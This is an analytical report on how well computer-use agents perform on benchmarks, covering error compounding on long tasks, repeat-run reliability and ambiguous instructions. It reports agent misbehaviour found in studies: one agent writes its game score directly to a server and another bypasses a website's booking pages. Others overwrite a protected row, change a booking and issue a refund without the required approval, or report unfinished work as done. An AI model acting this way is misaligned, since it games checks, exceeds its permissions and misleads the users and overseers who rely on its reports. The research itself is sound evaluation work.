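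Many of the instructions were also moderately ambiguous, and Epoch AI was surprised how often working out the intended meaning was by far the hardest part of a task. One instruction asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the intended meaning was clear. The checker tested whether the text had moved, so an agent that moved the box would fail even if it used the program correctly. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides or spreadsheets better were less likely to find a task hopelessly unclear, so an OSWorld score partly measures familiarity with those conventions.

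About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the checker requires noon for both pick-up and return, although the instruction doesn't mention a time. In another, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

Ten per cent of 361 tasks is about 36, and an agent that scores 90.2% fails about 35. These needn't be the same tasks, because the lax checkers pass some incorrect attempts and the OSWorld team has kept correcting the benchmark. Epoch AI found that the team had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the July repair. But at this level, a gain of two or three points could easily come from corrected tasks or lucky guesses about a text box, so it would be a mistake to assume that the agent has become better at operating the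 interface.

### The case that agents avoid the interface

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues the opposite. The company is developing a separate model for the motor side of computer use, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that existing agents do this badly, but its examples are still worth taking seriously.

In OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld with long tasks, some agents worked around the interface. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 ran its own JavaScript to read the site's source, found the internal address where the page sends bookings, and submitted the reservation there directly. It also combined two images with a Python script instead of using the image editor. In a game task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 by writing to the server.

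A script that combines two images correctly leaves the user with what they asked for. Booking through the internal address is riskier, because a website may show the cancellation terms or catch a double booking only on the pages that the agent skipped. An agent that writes a score to the server hasn't played the game, so a checker that accepts the score records a false pass.

Steelman Labs concludes that agents work around the interface because they can't use it as people do. It argues that this wastes computation, since a click should take less than reverse-engineering a website, and that agents trained this way don't generalise to real graphical software. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end.

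The office study tests the claim about ability fairly directly, because its agents had to use the interface. The best of them scored 98%. These models were newer than those Steelman Labs discusses, so its description may have been fair in July, but it no longer fits the leading models, at least in ordinary office software.

Steelman Labs is right that operating a program through screenshots is expensive, but the scripts it regards as a wasteful detour were cheaper when Artificial Analysis compared the two. Given the same office tasks with code tools and no browser, the top models scored two to three points higher for much less money. An average attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were $2.90 and $0.94. An agent's preference for code is therefore weak evidence that it can't operate the interface.

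Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from 75. That is still a long wait for a user, though Steel.dev puts the median time for a person on these tasks at about 1.6 hours.

Steelman Labs also relies on the low completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, where the best model in its July article finished 20.6% of the tasks. Steel.dev has since recorded completion rates above 30%. Changes to the benchmark may explain part of the increase, but general-purpose models have kept improving so quickly that they seem unlikely to be a dead end. The completion rate is also a poor measure of how well agents click, because they can fail such long tasks in many other ways.

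The evidence on generalisation is more mixed. OSWorld-Pro, which scores agents on subgoals, draws on 31 applications where OSWorld has 13, and it includes 19 versions of Linux. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of its tasks, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The drop is modest given that the tasks are also longer and involve an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34. The two benchmarks score success differently, so the eight-point gap is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that agents do somewhat worse on unfamiliar software and still complete most tasks.

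Steelman Labs makes its best point about interfaces that keep changing while the model thinks. It cites *WebGames* (2025), a set of browser challenges that range from basic operations to interactive games, and reports that people pass over 95% of them while models lag far behind. The office tasks don't test this, since a spreadsheet stays as it is until the agent acts. OSWorld does little to test it either, because XLANG Lab acknowledges that it largely avoided tasks that involve video or real-time operation. An agent with excellent results on both could still be very bad at pausing a video on the right frame.

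### What a near-perfect score establishes

A near-perfect score on short, clear tasks shows that an agent can navigate familiar software, enter what the task specifies and save the result, as long as the screen doesn't change while it works. The best model in the original OSWorld study completed 12.24% of the tasks, so agents have improved a lot in a little over two years.

It also changes how to interpret failures on harder work. If Claude Opus 5.5 gets the budget review wrong, the date picker is now unlikely to be the cause. It is more likely that the agent misread the calendar or made a bad assumption about which meeting the user meant. The office tasks offer little evidence about such assumptions, because the brief and the input files largely determine what the finished document should contain.

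Even for clearly specified work, 98% is too low for someone to stop checking the results. A manager who gave Opus all 52 office jobs could expect about 50 flawless files and two bad ones. Judging by the 349 reports that mentioned no problem, Opus would probably mark the bad ones as done.

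## Long tasks and why completion falls with length

The best agents now make very few mistakes in ordinary office software, but the leading run on OSWorld 2.0 left more than half of the tasks unfinished. Those tasks are far longer than a spreadsheet edit, but their length only partly explains the result, because tasks can be long in different ways.

A task can be long because it repeats one short job, such as moving forty meetings from Thursday to Friday. It can also be long because it combines unrelated jobs, such as moving a meeting, resizing a photo and clearing the browser's cookies. An agent that gets the photo wrong can still move the meeting correctly. In other long tasks, such as planning a team dinner on a budget, each step depends on earlier ones. The guest list determines which restaurants are big enough, and the restaurant determines the price. If the agent misses two guests at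 the start, it may book the wrong table and report the wrong cost.

Researchers measure a task's length in steps or in the time a person needs, and the two measures can give different results. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took an average of 67.5 steps and 201 seconds on its tasks, compared with 15 steps and 112 seconds on the original OSWorld. That is 4.5 times as many steps but less than twice the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time human experts need for each task to estimate the task length at which an agent reaches a given success rate (*Work Agents*, 2026).

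### How small errors compound

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting all of them right is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task about 4% of the time. These lengths come from *OSWorld 2.0*, which reports an average of about 30 steps per task for agents on the original OSWorld and 318 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the new tasks. To finish half of the 318-step tasks, an agent would need a per-step success rate of $p = 0.5^{1/318} \approx 0.998$, or about one error every 460 steps.

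The formula is surprisingly accurate on a first test. Leading agents in mid-2026 completed 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks. The new tasks take 10.6 times as many steps, so the formula predicts a completion rate between $0.79^{10.6}$ and $0.83^{10.6}$, or 8% to 14%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the new tasks when it took one action per step. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because the two sets of tasks differ in much more than length.

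The assumption of independence is false. The bunched checkpoint failures on OSWorld 2.0 suggested this, and the subgoal results that Wang and colleagues report for OSWorld-Pro show the same pattern. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on single subgoals, the formula predicts that the model would finish about $0.931^{9.2} \approx 52\%$ of tasks, but it finished 74.8%. For Claude Opus 5, the formula predicts 24%, but the model finished 75.7%. Leaving out infeasible subgoals would narrow these gaps only a little.

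The formula also doesn't account for repair, although an agent can often undo a wrong click with one more step. So $p$ has to mean the chance that a step leaves no lasting mistake, which depends on how well the agent checks its work as well as on how well it clicks. The value of $p$ may also change during a task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes "context rot", in which a model finds it harder to retrieve and use relevant information as the record of its earlier actions grows. If that happens, later steps are riskier than early ones, and agents complete fewer long tasks than the formula predicts.

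### How XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test long tasks whose steps depend on each other. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. These times are rough estimates, since two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as two to five hours, and the team combined the midpoints.

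About 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned a field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drafted tasks from online discussions and their own work experience. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but were expensive. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, because people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to string unrelated operations together. Most of the benchmark therefore consists of outsiders' careful reconstructions of professional work, which is a reason for caution in treating its scores as a measure of whole occupations.

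The tasks run on a desktop with 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and online banks. The imitations have different names from the originals, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail. Each task begins in a fictional user's workspace, where dates, amounts and messages are consistent across the sites. In some tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent can question a simulated user. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services.

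Two people then completed each task to check that the instruction and files were sufficient, and several leading agents attempted it. The team revised tasks that caused disagreement and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

The team also labelled each task with the challenges it contains. An average task has 2.7 of them.

| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
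| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Reconcile facts from separate emails, documents and records |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Place, align or time things exactly |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Find information that the request doesn't mention, for instance in an old form |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep a large set of rows, events or records correct |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust |
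| Multimodal editing | 30 | Create or edit images, video, audio or 3D models |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Take a procedure from a guide, video or example and adapt it |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Change the plan when new messages change the requirements |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that changes between looking and clicking |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice missing or invalid information and ask the user |

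### An expense claim in 493 steps

In Task 008, a user wants to claim back the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts should be in the user's inbox, the charges in a bank account, and the personal details in an earlier claim. A reimbursement guide is already open. *OSWorld 2.0* follows one agent through the task:

- By step 9, the agent has read the guide, which gives an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example).
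- From step 10, it searches the inbox for flight tickets and receipts. One rental receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax, so the agent has to pick out the total of $2,353.99.
- At step 139, it opens the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre.
- At step 249, it filters the bank records for travel and matches two flights and two rentals with their receipts.
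- At step 274, it runs a Python script that assembles three documents of evidence to attach.
- From step 290, it fills in the claim, adds five expense lines, attaches the documents and chooses an approver. It submits the claim at step 492.

The agent scored 76%, which counts as a failure under binary completion. The location for the daily allowance didn't match what the task required, and a few images were missing from the attachments.

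None of these mistakes stopped the agent. It could enter a wrong location in the form and continue for a hundred steps because the screen showed no error. The chance of an error-free run falls quickly as tasks get longer, but an agent can still get through most of a long task and earn most of the credit.

### A purchase order whose rules change

In Task 035, the agent helps an accountant decide which purchase requests to approve and enter in a form. A manager has posted rules about budgets, vendors and dates in a team chat, and has clarified some requests by direct message.

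While the agent is reading one colleague's request, a notification appears from the finance channel. Another message then reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. A later correction raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved hardware vendor. The agent must then go back through the form and find every entry the new rules affect.

Suppose the agent had already turned down a $1,500 laptop. That decision was correct at the time but may be wrong by the end of the task. The compounding formula doesn't cover this case, because an agent could make the right choice at every step and still submit the wrong form.

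GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases as new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 did not change that row but missed a late approval for a colleague's Salesforce request.

### Completion by length

The best result on OSWorld 2.0 at launch was 20.6% binary completion, by Claude Opus 4.8 at about $72 per task. *OSWorld 2.0* breaks down the results of four other models from that period by how long the tasks take people.

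| Time for a skilled person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Completion falls with length, and no model finished any of the 17 longest tasks. But an agent that completes 10% of such tasks on average would still have about a one-in-six chance of finishing none of the 17, so this result doesn't show that such tasks were impossible for these models.

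The decline doesn't fit the formula. If steps are proportional to human time, doubling a task's length should square the completion rate. Every task in the 90-to-137-minute group is at least twice as long as every task in the shortest group, so GPT-5.5's completion rate should have dropped from 24% to 6% or less. It dropped only to 16.7%, then fell steeply on tasks longer than 137 minutes. The groups are too small to show exactly where the steep decline begins. But length can't be the main reason that GPT-5.5 failed 76% of the shortest tasks.

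A larger step limit wouldn't have helped GPT-5.5 much, because it completed about 14% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It may have helped Claude Opus 4.7 more, since a shortage of steps or time significantly limited that model in 26 of its 108 runs.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the agents' behaviour in each run, and people then checked the labels. A run could have several labels.

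| Problem | GPT-5.5 runs (of 108) | Claude Opus 4.7 runs (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with a wrong detail | 92 | 91 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared the task done | 90 | 86 |
| Drifted from the plan or the instruction | 52 | 58 |
| Misread or misused something on the screen | 22 | 50 |

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the failures weren't caused by problems with basic control of the interface. That seems fair for GPT-5.5, which worked mostly through code and files, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which had trouble with the screen in nearly half of its runs.

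Many of the other problems came from lost information. Agents dropped requirements such as a file format or a naming rule. They often kept what they had learned only in their compressed reasoning, so a detail from an early email could be gone by the time they filled in the form. They also treated new messages as irrelevant, as in the purchase order task, and submitted work without checking it against the request, even when they had noticed a problem while working.

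Agents also spent little effort on fixing mistakes, even though they left errors in most of their finished work. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the activity of every model studied.

If poor record-keeping and checking cause many of the failures, better record-keeping and checking should raise completion without a better model. Ma and colleagues tried this with a harness that splits the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the requirements, the files produced and the facts found so far, and sets the next subtask. An executor carries it out without seeing the history of earlier subtasks. An auditor, which can look at the computer but not change anything, then checks what the executor did. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence that it has been met.

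On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work, the harness raised the completion rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%. On part of OSWorld 2.0, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 20.0% to 34.3%. Ma and colleagues report that this subset has 34 tasks, but the percentages match 7 and 12 tasks out of 35. Running three roles probably takes more computation. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the auditor from that of the written record or the fresh start for each subtask. Still, they suggest that changes outside the model can fix a good part of the failure on long tasks.

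Checking seems to help on short tasks too. The agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 3.3 points above the best entry on the official leaderboard. Its gains were largest on tasks where success depends on the exact state of a file or program, as one would expect from an agent that checks saved results. However, the paper does not state that checking caused these gains.

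### Tasks that people find easy

XLANG Lab compared how hard tasks were for people and for agents. It called a task easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes. A task was easy for agents if the average partial score of five models was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents.

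The 11.1% figure is unreliable because it can only be one task out of nine or two out of 18. The average also includes two weak models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, whose partial scores were about 22% over the whole benchmark, so a task that GPT-5.5 handled well could still count as hard.

The individual cases are more persuasive. In Task 052, the agent has to choose a suite on a hotel site where an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there after the button has moved. Longer reasoning gives the button more time to move. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout page in one run, but the advertisement still makes a short task hard for a reason unrelated to its length.

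*OSWorld 2.0* contrasts this with METR's findings on software tasks, where success depends mainly on how long a person would need. On desktop tasks, human time predicts how many steps an agent will take reasonably well, but it predicts whether the agent will succeed less reliably.

### Joining short tasks together

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length when the tasks in a sequence depend little on one another. It joined existing OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two, three or four and kept the original checkers. An agent completes a chain only if it passes every task in it.

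Tasks can't safely be chained in just any order, because one may close a program or delete a file that the next one needs. Siu and colleagues wrote rules to score which tasks could follow others, and a search program assembled chains from the compatible pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each chain could plausibly belong to one user's session, and rejected nine of 389.

Each agent attempted the chains in two ways, receiving either all the tasks in a single prompt or each task only after finishing the previous one. The total step limit was the same both ways, with 75 steps allowed for each task in the chain.

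The table compares the completion rates with those expected if each task in a chain succeeded or failed independently. An agent that passes 49% of individual tasks should then complete about $0.49^2 = 24\%$ of two-task chains, 12% of three-task chains and 6% of four-task chains. The prediction weights the three lengths equally, which is only approximately right.

| Model | Tasks given | Tasks passed | Chains predicted | Chains completed |
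|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 63% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One at a time | 50% | 15% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | All at once | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | One at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |

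The formula works quite well for these chains if whole tasks replace steps. Most chains fail simply because they contain two, three or four tasks, and the agent can fail any of them.

Having several goals in one prompt seems to cause failures that length alone doesn't, which may explain the low pass rates on individual tasks. In ChainWorld, GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains when it received the tasks one at a time as when it received them all at once. It passed only 49% of individual tasks when it received them all at once, while leading agents were completing around 80% of OSWorld at the time. Those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ChainWorld uses about half of OSWorld's tasks and its own test setup.

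Two differences in the procedure may exaggerate this effect. An agent that received all the tasks at once could spend most of its steps on one of them, while an agent that received them one at a time had at most 75 steps for each. The checker also scored each of these separate tasks immediately, so an agent didn't lose points if it later damaged its earlier work.

The number of tasks in a chain also doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty. With all the tasks in one prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 17% on two-task chains to 5% on four-task chains, but GPT-5.5 went from 24% to 4%, then back up to 13%. Siu and colleagues therefore don't treat length alone as a measure of difficulty.

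In a sample of 320 failed runs, 60% were near misses, in which the agent produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format. When tasks came one at a time, in 15% of the failures the agent declared a later task done after taking at most one action on it.

ChainWorld can't show what happens when an early mistake spoils later work. Wang and colleagues criticise it for this, describing its tasks as loosely connected.

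### Results for newer models

Completion on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled since launch, with Steel.dev listing 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a later version. That single figure doesn't show whether the gains came on short tasks or long ones.

OS-Omni, released in November 2026, shows that completion can vary widely between tasks of similar length, though it doesn't break down its results by length. Its 300 tasks cover Linux, Windows, macOS, Android, iOS and the web, and its annotators adjusted them so that a person would need a similar number of steps on each platform. People completed between 73% and 83% of the tasks on each platform, but Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% on Linux and 18.8% on iOS. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model overall, completed 85.4% on Linux and 41.7% on iOS. Differences this large must come mostly from the software, for instance from phone controls such as picker wheels.

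The newer agents still lose track of what they have done. Shen and colleagues describe one that submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another that made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. These errors may be partly due to their harness, which by default gave the model only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. An agent that made a transfer ten steps ago would have no record of it unless it had carried a note forward.

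## Reliability: succeeding every time

Suppose an agent moves the budget review correctly on Monday. Someone who wants to hand over their calendar needs to know whether the agent would do it again on Tuesday, given the same request and calendar. An average score isn't enough to tell them, because an agent that always fails a few tasks can have the same average as one that occasionally fails each task.

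### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

To tell these agents apart, researchers run each task several times from the same starting state and report three figures:

- average success, the share of all attempts that succeed (also written pass@1 or pass^1);
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds;
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

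$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of picks that contain no failure. With four successes in five attempts, there are ten ways to pick three attempts and four of them avoid the failure, which gives a pass^3 of 40%. Simply cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

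Suppose two imaginary agents attempt the same ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight and never the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^5 is $0.8^5$ and its pass@5 is $1 - 0.2^5$.

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

An office manager who wants invoices to go out every week without supervision should prefer the steady agent, and can learn which two jobs to keep doing by hand. A programmer with good automatic tests might prefer the erratic one, because the tests reject bad attempts and five attempts almost always include a good one.

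These agents are the two extremes. For an average success rate of $\bar p$, pass^k can be as low as $\bar p^k$, if the agent is equally likely to solve every task, or as high as $\bar p$, if it solves some tasks every time and the rest never. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified could therefore mean a pass^10 anywhere from 22% to 86%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) similarly criticises METR's work on task length for not analysing how results vary between repeated runs.

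### tau-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) brought pass^k into agent testing. The agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline by talking to a simulated customer, following a written company policy, and changing the database through tools instead of a screen. It passes if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% ($0.61^8$), so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks.

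Average scores on tau-bench are now much higher. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 81% and 87% on the three parts of the English original. They also found that about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were invalid, sometimes in ways that make a good agent look erratic. For example, a customer may have several payment cards, and the simulated user's instructions may not specify which one to use. The agent then has to guess which card the reference solution uses.

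The original scoring was also flawed because it excluded attempts in which the agent repeatedly returned an empty or malformed response. When Yano and colleagues counted these as failures, the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

Harder successors have brought scores down again. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) places the agent at a bank with about 700 policy and product documents. GPT-5.2 had the highest average success rate, 25.5%, and no agent's pass^4 exceeded 13.4%. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build the customer-service agent. Those built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for an expert's version.

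In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures on repeated runs. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks in areas such as hotel bookings, car insurance and office IT support. They ran each model 20 times on every task and checked the final records, including for unwanted changes.

| Model | Average success | pass^20 | pass^20 ÷ average success |
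|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

*SEATauBench* (2026) uses the ratio in the last column to separate consistency from ability. Here the ratio is roughly the share of a model's successes that came on tasks it never failed. Claude Opus 5's average is only nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it succeeded on every attempt at nearly three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so on about three-quarters of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

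### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Agents that operate a desktop show the same pattern as ThinkingBox agents, which work through tools. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (April 2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report that an agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% on OSWorld and a pass^10 of about 36%. They considered three possible causes of this inconsistency: chance during execution, unclear instructions, and the agent's own decisions about how to do the task. They ran 361 OSWorld tasks three times in each setting, changing one thing at a time, and compared results task by task.

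The researchers first tested the effect of randomness in the models. A language model normally draws each token at random, favouring likelier ones, but they made three smaller models always choose the likeliest token. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed three times running, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three models' average success rates were still higher than their pass^3 scores. The computer still varies between runs, since a window may open a moment later than before, and always choosing the likeliest token can leave a model stuck with a bad choice. Giving each agent a fixed plan as well made little consistent difference.

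Even changes to the look of the desktop had some effect. When the researchers varied the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. The researchers call all these changes cosmetic, though a new time zone might matter in a task that involves dates.

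The other two causes led to larger differences. The table gives pass^3 for each remedy.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
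| Clarified instruction and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Many of the original instructions had more than one reasonable reading. Asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed it for the open document, but the checker accepted only a change for the whole program. Agents on CAR-bench, another test that reports pass^3, also score lower on tasks that need disambiguation.

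However, some of the gains from clarification come from matching the instructions to faulty checkers. GPT-5 wrote the clarified instructions after reading the checker's code, so they describe whatever the checker accepts. One user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the faulty checker accepted exactly three. The clarified instruction specified three, and the agent went from no successes to three out of three. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count this as a benefit of clearer instructions, but the original request was already clear. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, though, 20 that made the task impossible and five that made it trivial.

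To study the agent's decisions, the researchers started from the clarified instructions. A language model compared successful and failed runs of a task and wrote a plan for the next attempts. This helped GPT-5 and, less steadily, Kimi. Claude got worse before partly recovering. The researchers suspect this was because Claude often worked through code, and the comparison missed the code's effects. The method also relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded and on repeating exactly the same task, so it would work better for a weekly report that someone has already checked a few times than for a new request.

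Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model development, while accuracy climbed steadily. It reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

### When a retry helps

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $r$ attempts is

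$$1-(1-p)^r$$

An agent that solves a task with probability $p = 0.5$ on each independent attempt has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three. Retries help with random failures like these, but not with consistent ones, where $p = 0$. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, found that GPT-6 Astra was consistent on one type of task: its pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task in all three attempts or in none.

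Most of the failures in the OSWorld study seem to have been closer to consistent than random. GPT-5's average success rate was 57.6%. If it had had that same chance on every attempt at every task, five retries would have raised the rate to over 99%. Retries with no explanation raised it to 64.5%, and retries with feedback to 73.0%. If an agent has concluded that it already set the default font, being told only that it failed gives it little reason to do anything different. Kimi K2.5 gained more from retries with no explanation than from clarified instructions, so more of its failures were probably random.

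Retrying also works only if something detects the failure and the failed attempt does no lasting harm. In a benchmark, the checker detects failures and the researchers can restore the starting state. A real hotel booking has neither safeguard. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded money that a second attempt wouldn't recover, and told the traveller it was done.

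Such a frequent failure calls for a change to the agent. Microsoft's researchers trained the model on other tasks, with rewards based on whether the final records were correct. Afterwards it left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed 20 times out of 20 rose from 38 (7%) to 107 (21%). Li and colleagues report a slightly higher figure for the same model before training.

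### Knowing that it has failed

An unreliable agent can still be useful if it reports its failures. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 80 right. If it flags 18 of the 20 failures, the user can redo those and is left with two errors. If it reports all 100 as done, the user has to check every one to find the failures.

People often call this ability calibration, but technically calibration only means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The erratic agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% confidence on every job, but the user still wouldn't know which jobs to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, the ability to tell its successes from its failures. Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, but discrimination has in some cases worsened.

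The false reports of finished work in the Office tasks support the same conclusion. Kundu and Milletari also describe an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room when that field in the booking was still empty. An agent could catch that error by rechecking the booking.

Having a second model review the work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench, and had a language model judge them. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least ten of these, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. Outside a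 benchmark, though, it may be hard to know in advance whether a change should happen.

Checking is least useful when the agent has misunderstood the request. In one OSWorld task, the user wanted to "add a note" to a slide, meaning speaker notes, but Kimi K2.5 added a comment. Checking its work would not have revealed the mistake, because the comment was where the agent meant to put it.

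## What makes a goal ambiguous, and why benchmarks avoid it

A user who asks an agent to "add a note" to a slide may want speaker notes or a comment. To avoid adding the wrong one, the agent has to notice that the request is unclear, then decide whether to look for the answer, ask the user or guess.

A goal is underspecified if the instruction leaves out information needed to know what the user wants, and ambiguous if it fits two or more different outcomes. "Book a flight" is underspecified. "Book a flight to Portland" is also ambiguous, because there is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine. But an agent's best choice depends on why the request is unclear, so it helps to separate five cases.

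### Five kinds of unclear request

Some requests leave out a fact that only the user knows. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework describing what agents should be able to do, uses "book a flight" as its example for computer use. The agent can't begin without the cities and the date. If the user has only just decided to travel, the agent can't find these details by searching, so it should ask for them.

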